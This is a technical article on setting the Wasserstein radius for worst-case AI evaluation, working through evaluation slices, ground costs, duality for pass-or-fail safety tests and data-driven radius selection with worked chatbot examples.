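# Setting the Robustness Radius for Worst-Case AI Evaluation from Differences Between Evaluation Slices

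## Evaluation slices, distribution shift and worst-case scores

AI evaluators usually run a system on a set of test inputs, mark each output as a success or a failure, and report the share that failed. In worst-case evaluation, they also report a worst-case score, which is the highest failure rate the system could show if its inputs came from a different distribution within a chosen distance, or radius, ε, of the distribution the test set was drawn from. A larger radius includes more distributions, so the worst-case score can only rise or stay the same as ε grows. The method comes from operations research and statistics, where it is called distributionally robust optimisation.

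### An average belongs to its mix

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, reports attack-success rates (the share of attack prompts that succeed) for the same models in many languages. Attacks on Olmo-32B, an open model, succeeded 7.8% of the time in Amharic and 25.8% of the time in Albanian. A test set split nine to one in favour of Amharic would give an average of 9.6%, and the opposite split would give 24.0%. Llama-70B has the reverse pattern, with 9.6% in Amharic and 4.0% in Albanian, so which model appears safer also depends on the mix. With these two languages alone, Olmo-32B has the lower average only if Albanian makes up less than about 8% of the prompts.

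A test set's inputs come from the evaluation distribution, and the inputs a system receives in use come from the deployment distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between the two distributions. A slice is a part of the evaluation data whose members share a known attribute, such as a language, a hospital site, a year or a prompt template.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists distributional validity, a match between test inputs and deployment inputs, among the minimum conditions for inferring anything about deployment from a test. She treats having enough prompts as a separate condition. Ten times as many attacks in the same nine-to-one mix would make the 9.6% figure more precise, but it would still describe the wrong population for a service whose users write in Albanian.

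Distribution shifts either change the proportions of familiar slices or introduce inputs from a previously unseen slice. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying shift, covers both. In its satellite-image task, which is to classify how a building or piece of land is used, one model reached 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa.

The mix matters more in some evaluations than in others. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, reweighted the prompts of four major benchmarks and found that scores changed by up to 10% and ranks by up to five places among 14 models. By contrast, *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) weighted the subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, in three ways, one of which doubled the weight of 23 scientific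 and quantitative subjects. The ranking stayed the same even though absolute scores changed, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct leading Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct by about ten percentage points each time. A reweighted average always stays within the range of its slice scores, so the mix hardly matters when those scores are similar.

### Slices in practice: LMArena

LMArena, renamed Arena in January 2026, is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read two language models' answers side by side and vote for the better one, and these votes feed a widely used ranking. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang et al., 2026) takes the votes released for April to July 2025, keeps 23 models and splits the votes by prompt language, the only group label in the data. Of the 37,109 votes, 26,172 were on English prompts, 4,842 on Polish, 3,530 on Russian and 2,565 on Chinese. About 70% of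 the votes behind a pooled ranking therefore come from people writing in English.

In the English slice, voters preferred o4 Mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while in the Polish, Russian and Chinese slices they preferred Gemini. Khalaf and colleagues give this pair a reversal rate of 42%, and the rates for their five most contested pairs range from 42% to 47%. The non-English slices for this pair are small, with 28 comparisons in Polish, 11 in Russian and 10 in Chinese, against 115 in English, and a majority among ten votes can easily be luck. The rate also depends almost entirely on the English share of the votes, since the probability that exactly one of two randomly drawn comparisons is in English is 2 × (115/164) × (49/164), or 0.42. It shows that the preference changes direction between languages but doesn't measure the size of the change.

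Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted the same release by topic rather than language and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development. More than a thousand prompts contained only a greeting, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends reweighting such scores to match the intended deployment, where possible. This is the obvious remedy for an evaluator who knows the deployment mix, but many don't know it before release.

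### Measuring how far one distribution lies from another

An evaluator who cannot specify the deployment distribution may still be willing to say that it will be close to the evaluation distribution. This requires a measure of closeness, such as the Wasserstein distance. The evaluator first chooses a ground distance, which measures how far apart two individual inputs are. The Wasserstein distance is then the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

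Take a customer-service chatbot, with invented figures, and sort its prompts by the number of typing errors they contain.

| Typing errors in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test prompts | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of prompts in use | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Failure rate | 2% | 10% | 30% |

The ground cost here is the difference in the number of errors. To turn the test shares into the shares in use, 30% of the prompts have to leave the zero-error column. Moving 10% to the one-error column, at a cost of 1 each, and 20% to the two-error column, at a cost of 2 each, gives an average cost of 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5. Moving all 30% to the two-error column and then 10% back to the one-error column would give 0.7. The Wasserstein distance between the two histograms is the minimum average cost, which is 0.5 because every plan must move at least 30% of the prompts across the gap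 between zero and one error and at least 20% across the gap between one and two.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, give the general definition, which for two distributions P and Q and a ground cost c reads

$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,[\,c(z,z')\,].$$

Here π ranges over all transport plans, which are the joint distributions with first marginal P and second marginal Q. This is the distance of order 1. Higher orders raise the length of each move to a power before averaging, so long moves count for more. Ehyaei and colleagues prefer this distance to f-divergences, which compare probabilities point by point. These ignore how far apart two inputs are and can fail when two distributions have no inputs in common.

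The choice of ground cost matters a lot, since each choice gives a different distance between the same two distributions. Counting typing errors is easy, but measuring how far apart two prompts are in meaning is much harder.

### The ambiguity ball and the worst-case score

The ambiguity ball is the set of all distributions within Wasserstein distance ε of the evaluation distribution P. The worst-case score is the highest expected loss over that set:

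$$\sup_{Q:\ W(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,[\,\ell(z)\,].$$

The loss ℓ(z) can be any measure of how badly the system does on input z. If it equals 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, its expected value is the failure rate. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) study this construction in general in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, usually centring the ball on the collected sample in place of the unknown P. At radius zero, the formula gives the ordinary sample average, as *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes. The same paper explains that the definition needs a supremum (the least upper bound) rather than a maximum because, in some problems, distributions inside the ball get arbitrarily close to the worst value but none reaches it.

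The chatbot fails on 7.2% of test prompts. Suppose ε is 0.5, so an adversary can change the number of errors by an average of up to 0.5 per prompt, and assume for now that no prompt has more than two errors. Moving a prompt from one error to two raises its chance of failure by 20 points per added error, compared with 14 for a move from zero to two and 8 for a move from zero to one. To maximize the failure rate, the adversary first moves all the one-error prompts to two errors, which uses 0.3 of the 0.5, and then uses the remaining 0.2 to move another 10% of prompts from zero errors to two. Half the prompts now have no errors and half have two, and the failure rate is 16.0%.

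The mix in use lies at exactly the same distance, 0.5, and its failure rate is 13.6%. The worst-case score covers this rate with some margin, but that score comes from a population in which nobody makes typing errors, and no real group of customers is like that. The population still counts because the guarantee applies to the whole ball, including its implausible members.

### A fixed system and a trained one

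Most of the theory was developed for robust training, in which a developer searches for the model parameters with the lowest worst-case loss, so the radius affects the system itself. In robust evaluation, the system is fixed and the radius changes only the reported number. In *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) explicitly study evaluation instead of training, after noting that algorithms designed to withstand shift have degraded markedly in practice. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) call evaluation the narrower goal and point out that it works for any model, however it was trained.

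A poor choice of ε is easier to detect in training than in evaluation. A developer who trains with a poor radius gets a poor model, can discover this on held-out data and can try another radius. An evaluator can't learn from the system under test that the radius is poor, because every ε gives the correct worst-case score for shifts up to that size. Held-out data from the same source can't show which size is worth testing.

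### Worst cases without a ball

The simplest way to define a worst case is to score the system on each known slice and report the worst result, which for the chatbot is a failure rate of 30%. This requires knowing which slices matter, and *BehaviorBox* (2025), which presents a method for finding detailed differences between language models, notes that this is often hard to know in advance. The worst slice can also change between measurements. In the multilingual toxicity task of *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of prompt optimisation, performance on Amharic improved, but the worst-group score did not reflect the gain because a different group now had the lowest score.

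A milder version keeps the slices but varies their weights. Khalaf and colleagues let up to a fraction ρ of the total weight move between slices. Setting ρ = 0 keeps the pooled mix, while ρ = 1 allows any mix, so the worst score is again that of the worst slice. For small ρ, converting a formula in their appendix from win rates to losses gives a worst score equal to the average plus ρ times the gap between the best and worst slices. For the chatbot, shifting a tenth of the weight gives 7.2 + 0.1 × 28 = 10.0%.

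In Li and colleagues' method, the evaluator chooses attributes such as age and race instead of naming slices, then looks for the worst expected loss over every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. To find it, the evaluator estimates the expected loss for each combination of attributes and averages it over the worst α of the population. For the chatbot at α = 20%, the worst fifth consists of the two-error prompts and a third of the one-error prompts, and the chatbot fails on 20% of them. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, refine the method by holding some variables constant. A hospital can then estimate how a diagnostic model would perform if doctors ordered different tests for the same patients.

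All of these methods reweight data that the evaluator already has. Subbaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that data from an emergency department cannot support a reliable estimate for an intensive care unit, because some events occur only in intensive care. A Wasserstein ball can include distributions that place weight on cases absent from the test set, such as chatbot prompts with three typing errors. The evaluator must then test the system on such prompts or assume a bound on how quickly failures increase with distance from the test data.

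However, the ball does not automatically include reweightings of the slices. In their fairness audits, Ehyaei and colleagues assign an infinite transport cost to changing a person's sensitive attribute or label, so every distribution in their ball has the same group shares as the original, whatever the radius. Ruling out changes to a prompt's language in the same way would fix the language mix, and the evaluation would miss the first worry about Olmo-32B. Blanchet and colleagues penalize moving inputs and reweighting them separately, so a tester can allow either or both.

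### Who sets ε

The shares ρ and α are easy to interpret, and an evaluator can sometimes set them from the sizes of the groups that need protection. For a drug-dosing model, Li and colleagues set α at 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. They object that distance-based sets of distributions are often chosen for mathematical convenience and are hard to interpret. The objection is reasonable, because a radius of 0.5 between lists of numbers that encode prompts would probably mean nothing to a product manager, although a radius of half a typing error per prompt would.

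Yet whether a system passes can depend on the radius. With the same system, test set and ground cost, the chatbot's score is 7.2% at ε = 0, 12.2% at ε = 0.25 and 16.0% at ε = 0.5. A regulator who tolerates scores up to 15% would pass it at ε = 0.25 and reject it at ε = 0.5, so a developer who picks ε after seeing these scores can control whether it passes.

Ehyaei and colleagues calibrate the radius to the sample size, which accounts for the error of having seen only some inputs but doesn't address how far deployment will drift. Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, use the data to set the size of a shift in one feature's mean, rather than the radius. They move the mean of a feature, such as age, as far as that feature's 5th or 95th percentile and look for the nearest distribution with that mean. Blanchet and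 colleagues compute the smallest perturbation that brings a model to a stated level of risk, but someone must still judge whether a shift of that size is likely. Slice benchmarking sets the radius from the distances between existing slices of the data.

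## What the radius does to a worst-case score

A radius of 0.5 has no meaning until the evaluator defines the distance between two inputs. The chatbot's worst-case score of 16.0% at ε = 0.5 came from counting each typing error added or removed as a distance of 1. Suppose the evaluator instead assigns a distance of 1 to any change in the number of errors, however large. With the same ε, an adversary can take half of all the prompts from no errors to two, and the worst-case score rises to 21.2%. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that, when all distinct inputs are a distance of 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance becomes the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move at all.

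Changing the units of the ground cost is harmless if the radius is converted to match. For example, counting errors in pairs halves every ground cost and every distance between distributions, so a ball of radius 0.25 contains the same distributions as the old ball of radius 0.5. Changing the shape of the ground cost, as the flat charge does, puts different distributions in the ball, and no conversion factor can correct for that. A radius measured with one way of comparing prompts therefore can't be reused with another.

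### A measure that needs no ground cost

The f-divergences avoid the problem because they compare only probabilities. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each input. *Externally Valid Policy Choice* (Adjaho and Christensen, 2022) uses an invented example to show what comparing only probabilities leaves out. In the example, families receive cash payments meant to improve their children's education, and the distribution of distances from home to school shifts.

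| Distance to school | 1 mile | 2 miles | 10 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment, in a middle-income country | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Target in another middle-income country | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Target in a low-income country | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Both targets have a KL divergence of 1.456 from the experiment, because each swaps an 80% share with a 10% share and KL divergence doesn't depend on which distances have those shares. With miles as the ground distance, the Wasserstein distance is 0.70 for the first target, because 70% of households move by one mile, and 5.60 for the second, because 70% move by eight.

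Converting miles to kilometres would change 0.70 to 1.13 but leave the KL divergence at 1.456, because KL divergence doesn't use the mileage. It ignores distance for the same reason, so its independence from units is not clearly an advantage.

Adjaho and Christensen then change the experiment so that nobody lives ten miles from school. The KL divergence of either target from the experiment becomes infinite, so no KL ball of finite radius around the experiment includes either target, while the Wasserstein distances are 1.40 and 6.50. An AI evaluator would have the same problem with a test set that has no prompts in a language some users write in.

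### From distance to expected loss

A distance between distributions limits the change in a score only if similar inputs have similar losses. The usual way to state this is the Lipschitz condition, under which changing an input at ground cost c changes the loss by at most L × c, for some constant L. Take any transport plan π that turns P into Q. The difference in expected loss is the average change in loss along the plan, so

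$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell(z')-\ell(z)]\le L\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(z,z')].$$

This holds for every transport plan, including the one that minimizes the average distance moved. That minimum is the Wasserstein distance, so expected loss changes by at most L times that distance, and the worst-case score within radius ε is at most the ordinary score plus Lε.

The chatbot's failure rate rises fastest between one error and two, at 20 points per error. At ε = 0.25 the bound is 7.2 + 0.25 × 20 = 12.2%, which equals the worst-case score. At ε = 0.5 the bound is 17.2%, a little above the worst-case score of 16.0%, because not all of the adversary's moves add 20 points per error.

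An evaluator who knows nothing about the loss except L can't improve on this bound in general. When the ground cost is a metric (symmetric, with no shortcut through a third point), the Wasserstein distance equals the largest difference in expected value between the two distributions for any function with L = 1. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives this result, known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, and also shows that the bound is exact for any convex Lipschitz loss on an unbounded space. In that case the adversary approaches the bound by moving an ever smaller share of the probability ever further. This doesn't work for failure rates because they can't exceed 100%, and at large radii the bound is useless. At ε = 5, for example, it would allow the chatbot a failure rate of up to 107.2%.

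The constant L is an assumption, often a strong one. Bouyamourn (2026), in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, studies how to choose sites for field experiments whose results should carry over to other places. He assumes that a policy's effect changes by at most L per unit of difference between sites, and he considers the problem infeasible without some link between site differences and policy effects. His assumption covers both observed and unobserved site characteristics. Evaluation slices can also differ in unobserved ways. A distance computed from recorded attributes omits those differences, so L times that distance can be too small.

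### A radius that equals a change in an average

Adjaho and Christensen choose their ground cost so that L equals 1. They study the average treatment effect, which is the average, over a population, of the difference between each person's outcome with a treatment and without it. Each point in their distributions is a person with characteristics x, an untreated outcome y₀ and a treated outcome y₁, and the ground cost adds up the changes in all three:

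$$d=|y_0-\tilde y_0|+|y_1-\tilde y_1|+b(x,\tilde x).$$

A person's treatment effect, y₁ − y₀, can change by no more than this cost, so the average effect can change by no more than ε. Lowering every treated outcome by ε has a cost of exactly ε and lowers the average effect by ε, so the limit is attainable. By their Proposition 2.1, the average treatment effect over the ball ranges from its value in the experiment minus ε to that value plus ε.

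The radius is now in the units of the outcome. If the outcome is income, ε is an amount of money, and a policymaker can discuss whether the effect of a programme might be that much smaller elsewhere. The average untreated outcome can also differ by up to ε in either direction, and Adjaho and Christensen use this range to calibrate ε from Kenyan business profits. Characteristics in other units need converting first. For a single characteristic, their recommended weighting makes a change of one standard deviation count as much as a change of one standard deviation in the untreated outcome.

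Proposition 2.1 assumes that outcomes have no upper or lower limit. For outcomes of 0 or 1, Adjaho and Christensen cap the range, because the average effect must lie between −1 and 1. Kimura and Tamano (2026) derive the corresponding result for a single rate in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, which is about adding patients from an earlier clinical trial to a current one. They also define the ground cost as the change in characteristics plus the change in outcome, so the highest response rate in the ball is the current rate plus ε, capped at 100%.

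For the chatbot, this rule would add the radius of 0.03 to the failure rate of 7.2% and give a worst case of 10.2%, without using any information about how the chatbot reacts to typing errors. The rule is this simple because it lets the adversary change a pass into a failure without changing the prompt. That makes sense in medicine, where similar patients can respond differently after standard care changes. But a fixed AI system with a fixed grader has the same chance of failing on a given prompt before and after release, so only the prompts can shift. The ball should therefore contain only distributions of prompts, and ε then no longer translates directly into percentage points of failure rate.

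The choice also affects comparisons between systems. If outcomes can shift freely, every system's worst-case score is its own failure rate plus the same ε, so the radius cannot change their order, except by tying them at 100%. Adjaho and Christensen prove the equivalent for treatment policies when characteristics stay fixed. When characteristics can shift too, worst-case welfare falls faster for some policies than for others. In one of their numerical examples, the same policy achieves the same welfare in two populations, but as ε grows from zero, its worst-case welfare falls twice as fast in the second. There, people with large treatment effects are close to the boundary between those who receive the treatment and those who don't, so a small shift in characteristics puts them on the wrong side.

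### Pass-or-fail tests

Many safety tests grade each prompt as a pass or a failure, and for these tests too, the distance to a boundary matters. Let A be the set of all prompts on which the system fails, including untried ones, and let d(X, A) be the ground cost of changing prompt X into the nearest prompt in A. This distance is zero if X already fails. The Lipschitz bound tends to be loose for such tests because it applies the same constant L to every prompt, even those far from any failure. If even one passing prompt lies at distance 0.2 from a failing one, the loss rises from 0 to 1 over that distance, so L must be at least 5.

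Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, give an exact formula, which holds for any closed set A:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W(P,Q)\le\varepsilon} Q(A)=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(0,\,1-\lambda\,d(X,A))\big]\Big\}.$$

The left side is the worst-case failure rate, a maximum over infinitely many distributions. The right side is a minimum over a single number, λ, and it involves only the evaluation distribution P. Optimisation researchers call the right side the dual of the left.

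One can read λ as a penalty per unit of distance. A failure is worth 1 to the adversary, and moving prompt X into A incurs a penalty of λ d(X, A). The adversary therefore gains 1 − λ d(X, A) if that is positive, and otherwise gains 0 by leaving the prompt where it is. Every λ gives a valid upper limit on the failure rate under Q. A prompt moved into A travels at least d(X, A), so the value of the failure is at most this gain plus λ times the distance travelled. For a prompt that ends outside A, the value is 0 and the same inequality holds trivially. Averaging over all prompts shows that the failure rate under Q is at most the average gain plus λε, since the average distance is at most ε.

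The harder half of the theorem is that the best λ leaves no gap. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, note that when there are finitely many possible inputs, this is ordinary linear programming duality. Their general version replaces pass or fail with any suitable loss, and it reproduces the chatbot's score. With ε = 0.5 and a penalty of λ = 14 points per error, a one-error prompt moved to two errors contributes 30 − 14 = 16 points, and a zero-error prompt contributes 2 points whether it moves or not. The average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 16 + 0.1 × 30 = 9.0, and adding 14 × 0.5 gives 16.0%.

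Now take a safety test with invented figures. The system fails on 1% of the prompts, another 9% lie at distance 0.2 from a failing prompt, and the remaining 90% lie at distance 1. The expression to minimize is

$$\lambda\varepsilon+0.01+0.09\max(0,1-0.2\lambda)+0.90\max(0,1-\lambda).$$

This expression is piecewise linear in λ, with bends at λ = 1 and λ = 5, so its minimum must be at λ = 0, 1 or 5.

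| Radius ε | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 9.2% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.018 | 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 13.2% | 26.0% | 13.2% |

The adversary's side of the calculation gives the same results. Turning a prompt from the 9% group into a failure moves it a distance of 0.2, so a budget of 0.01 converts 5% of all prompts. Together with the original 1%, that makes 6%. A budget of 0.018 converts the whole group. With a budget of 0.05, the adversary has 0.032 left after converting the group and uses it on prompts at distance 1, adding 3.2% for a total of 13.2%.

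Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, recognize this as a fractional knapsack problem, which is like filling a bag of limited size with divisible goods. The best solution is greedy. It converts the prompts nearest to failure first and works outwards until the budget runs out. They show that, for a small enough radius ε, the worst-case error rate is the ordinary rate plus ε divided by the smallest distance from a passing prompt to a failure. In the example that is 1% + ε/0.2. Two systems with the same failure rate can therefore have very different worst-case scores, and at small radii the better score goes to the system whose closest passing prompt is further from failure.

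The optimal λ is the rate at which the worst-case score rises with ε. In the example, it is 5 while the adversary is still converting the 9% group and 1 afterwards. Misjudging the radius by 0.005 therefore changes the score by 2.5 points near ε = 0.01 but by only half a point near ε = 0.05. With real data, too, the slope never increases as the radius grows, because the adversary starts with the prompts closest to failure. A given error in ε therefore changes the score most at small radii, when many prompts lie close to failure.

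Blanchet and Murthy show that if the distances d(X, A) are spread smoothly, with no large group of prompts at exactly the same distance, the worst-case failure rate equals the share of test prompts within distance 1/λ of a failure, where λ is the optimal dual variable. Taking the worst case over the ball is then equivalent to enlarging the set of failures by that margin and counting the test prompts inside it. When many prompts share a distance, as in the example, the adversary may be able to turn only some of them into failures. At ε = 0.01 the cut-off distance is 0.2, and the adversary converts five ninths of the prompts at that distance.

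### The unknown distance to failure

The formula is easy to compute once the evaluator knows the distance d(X, A), but usually nobody knows it. For a simple rule, the distance has a closed form. When a policy treats everyone whose weighted score exceeds a threshold, Adjaho and Christensen find a person's distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between score and threshold by the length of the vector of weights. A language model has no such formula, and its failing prompts can be scattered in ways that the test set doesn't reveal.

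One substitute for the true distance d(X, A) is the distance to the nearest failing prompt that testers have found. This is never smaller than the true distance, and it may be larger because an undiscovered failure may lie closer. The resulting worst-case score is therefore either correct or too low. Suppose that in the safety test the 90% group lies at distance 0.5 from failures that nobody has found. At ε = 0.05, the leftover budget of 0.032 then converts 6.4% of the prompts instead of 3.2%, and the worst-case score rises from 13.2% to 16.4%. A more thorough search brings the estimate closer to the truth but can't prove that no closer failure exists. Guaranteeing an upper limit on the score requires a lower limit on d(X, A), which in turn requires an assumption about the system, such as a Lipschitz constant for the probability of failure.

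### Average movement and largest movement

So far the radius has limited the average movement of the prompts, which is what the Wasserstein distance of order 1 measures. Under that limit, the adversary in the safety test left most prompts alone and moved a few far enough to fail. With the distance of order infinity, the radius limits how far every prompt can move. This distance is the smallest number r for which some transport plan turns one distribution into the other without moving any probability further than r. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization* explains, it depends only on the longest move, regardless of how much probability is moved that far.

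For a pass-or-fail test, the worst-case score of order infinity is simply the share of test prompts that lie within the radius of a failure. The two orders give very different results for the invented safety test:

| Radius | Worst-case score, order 1 | Worst-case score, order infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.0% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 13.2% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 28.2% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 58.2% | 10% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

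Intermediate orders give intermediate scores. Order 2 takes the root of the average squared movement, so a radius of 0.05 limits the average squared movement to 0.0025. Converting a prompt in the near group takes a squared movement of 0.04, so the adversary can convert 6.25% of the prompts, which gives a score of 7.25%.

Order infinity matches the standard setting of adversarial machine learning, where an attacker may alter each input slightly, for example by changing an image's pixels too little for a person to notice. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that the expected loss under such an attacker equals the worst-case score over the order-infinity ball if the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values, as pass-or-fail losses do. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves the same result. The 2018 paper also shows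 that, at equal radius, the order-infinity score never exceeds any finite-order score. This is because if no prompt moves further than ε, the average movement can't exceed ε, so the order-1 ball contains the order-infinity ball.

An evaluator who has already tested how the system handles small changes to each prompt can use the result to limit the worst-case failure rate. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves that for any distribution within order-1 Wasserstein distance μ of the original, the failure rate is at most the per-prompt adversarial failure rate at radius R plus μ/R. The second term covers prompts that move further than R, which can make up at most a share μ/R of all prompts when the average movement is μ. The evaluator can choose R freely. In the safety test with μ = 0.05, an R just below 1 gives a limit of about 15% (10% plus slightly more than 5%),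 compared with the exact value of 13.2%. An R of 0.2 would give 35%.

The order doesn't always matter. Adjaho and Christensen show that when only unbounded outcomes can shift, worst-case welfare falls by exactly ε for every finite order. The adversary then does best by lowering everyone's relevant outcome by the same amount, and a uniform shift has the same length in every order. Pass-or-fail scores do depend on the order, because moving a prompt only part of the way to a failure doesn't lower the score.

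In slice benchmarking, the evaluator therefore has to use the same order to measure the distance between slices and to build the ball. The chatbot's test prompts and the prompts it receives in use are 0.5 apart in order 1 but 1 apart in order infinity, because some prompts must gain a whole error. A ball of order 1 with radius 0.5 gives a worst-case score of 16.0%, and a ball of order infinity with radius 1 gives 18.0%. Both balls include the mix of prompts in use, which has a failure rate of 13.6%. If the evaluator uses the order-1 radius of 0.5 in a ball of order infinity, no prompt can gain an error and the score stays at 7.2%, well below the failure rate in use. The opposite mistake, using a radius of 1 in a ball of order 1, raises the score to 23.0%.

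## Radii chosen to cover sampling error

The usual methods for choosing a radius from data treat the test prompts as a random sample from the evaluation distribution. They centre the ball on the sample and choose a radius that covers the likely difference between the sample and that distribution. If an evaluator draws 100 prompts from the chatbot's evaluation distribution, the shares with no, one and two typing errors will differ slightly from the true shares. Under a normal approximation, the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the evaluation distribution averages 0.06 errors per prompt and stays below about 0.13 in 95% of samples. With 10,000 prompts, both figures are a tenth as large.

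This calculation uses the true shares, which an evaluator doesn't know. The standard methods replace them with a theoretical bound or the sample, and their guarantees differ.

### Making the ball contain the sampled distribution

A concentration bound limits the probability that a sample lies far from its source. In *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use one for inputs that consist of m numbers. If extreme values are rare enough, then for any radius ε up to 1 and any m other than 2,

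$$\Pr\{W(P,\hat P_N)\ge\varepsilon\}\le c_1\exp\!\big(-c_2N\varepsilon^{\max(m,2)}\big).$$

Here P̂ is the sample of N inputs, and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on how rare extreme values are. Setting the right side equal to a tolerated error probability β and solving for ε gives, for large enough N, the radius

$$\varepsilon_N(\beta)=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)}.$$

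The ball of this radius contains P with probability at least 1 − β, and when it does, the worst-case score is at least as high as the true expected loss. The guarantee doesn't depend on the loss, so the same sample and radius can be used for many systems at once.

The drawback is that the exponent makes the radius shrink slowly when each input consists of many numbers. Halving the radius takes four times as much data with one number per input, but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much with ten. This is because probability has to be moved from every region of the space to the nearest sample points. Ten points spaced 0.1 apart can cover an interval of length 1, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length needs about ten billion points at the same spacing.

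Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using this radius in practice. The constants come from a proof and make the ball larger than necessary, and the formula ignores the data in the sample. The worst-case score can also exceed the true loss when P lies outside the ball, so the bound on the score doesn't require the ball to contain P.

### Held-out data and resampling

Most practitioners tune the radius instead. In the holdout method, they fit a decision to part of the data at several candidate radii and keep the radius whose decision does best on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with a different part held out each time and averages the chosen radii. Both methods are meant to give a low loss on new data from the same source, but neither guarantees that the ball contains that source's distribution.

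Evaluating a fixed system involves no decision to tune, so the relevant method is the one Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use when they only want to bound a probability. In each round, they hold out a smaller part of the data and choose the smallest radius at which the worst-case score from the rest reaches the plain average in the held-out part. Take 500 chatbot prompts in five random groups of 100, with 5, 5, 7, 9 and 10 failures, and suppose that each 0.05 of radius adds one percentage point to the worst-case score, as it does for the chatbot at small radii. Holding out the group with 10 failures leaves 26 failures among 400 prompts, or 6.5%. The radius has to add 3.5 points to reach 10%, so it must be 0.175. Holding out the group with 9 failures gives a radius of 0.1125. The other three groups have lower failure rates than the prompts left behind, so their radius is zero. The average of the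 five radii is 0.0575, which reflects typical noise between random parts of one dataset and carries no confidence level.

Bootstrapping adds a confidence level. The evaluator draws N inputs from the sample with replacement and validates on the original inputs left out, about a third of the total. After, say, 50 repetitions, the evaluator picks the smallest radius at which the worst-case score covers the validation average in at least 90% of the repetitions. The resulting bound should hold with about 90% confidence, but only for the loss being evaluated.

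Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn compared these methods on a simulated investment problem with ten assets, where the assets with higher average returns were also riskier. They chose each portfolio to minimize a weighted sum of its average loss and the average of its worst 20% of losses. Because they had specified the distribution of returns, they could calculate each portfolio's true performance. Across 200 simulation runs, performance improved as the radius grew to a critical value and then got worse.

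The radii from the holdout method, cross-validation and bootstrapping all shrank towards zero as the sample size N grew, roughly in proportion to 1/√N. The concentration radius for ten assets shrinks only as N^(−1/10). A hundredfold increase in data therefore divides the first three radii by about 10 and the concentration radius by about 1.6. The bootstrapped bounds were still cautious, holding noticeably more often than the 75% and 90% targets.

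In a second experiment, which is closer to evaluating a fixed system, they bounded the probability that a portfolio would beat the three riskiest assets. The cross-validated radius shrank even faster here. They conjecture that a radius used in optimisation has to offset a bias as well as noise, because the optimiser picks whichever portfolio happened to look best in the sample. If an evaluator hasn't used the test set to choose the system, the radius only has to cover the noise.

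Cross-validation also has weaker theoretical support than its popularity suggests. In *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, Blanchet and colleagues warn that the holdout method can fail to identify the best decision in regression even with unlimited data. They also doubt that the usual five folds are always appropriate.

### Covering the best decision

The Wasserstein profile method, which the same tutorial explains, requires the ball to contain some distribution under which the truly best decision would also be best, but not necessarily P itself. For a smooth, convex loss, a decision θ is best when the expected derivative of the loss at θ is zero. The profile function at θ is the lowest transport cost of changing the sample into a distribution that satisfies this condition. Blanchet and colleagues derive how this value varies from sample to sample at the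 true best decision and set the radius at, for example, its 95th percentile.

For example, suppose we estimate an average with squared error as the loss, so the best decision is the true mean. If the transport cost is squared distance, moving every point by the gap between the sample mean and the true mean gives the sample the true mean at the lowest transport cost. The profile function is then the square of that gap. In 95% of large samples the gap is at most 1.96σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation, so the radius is the usual margin of error.

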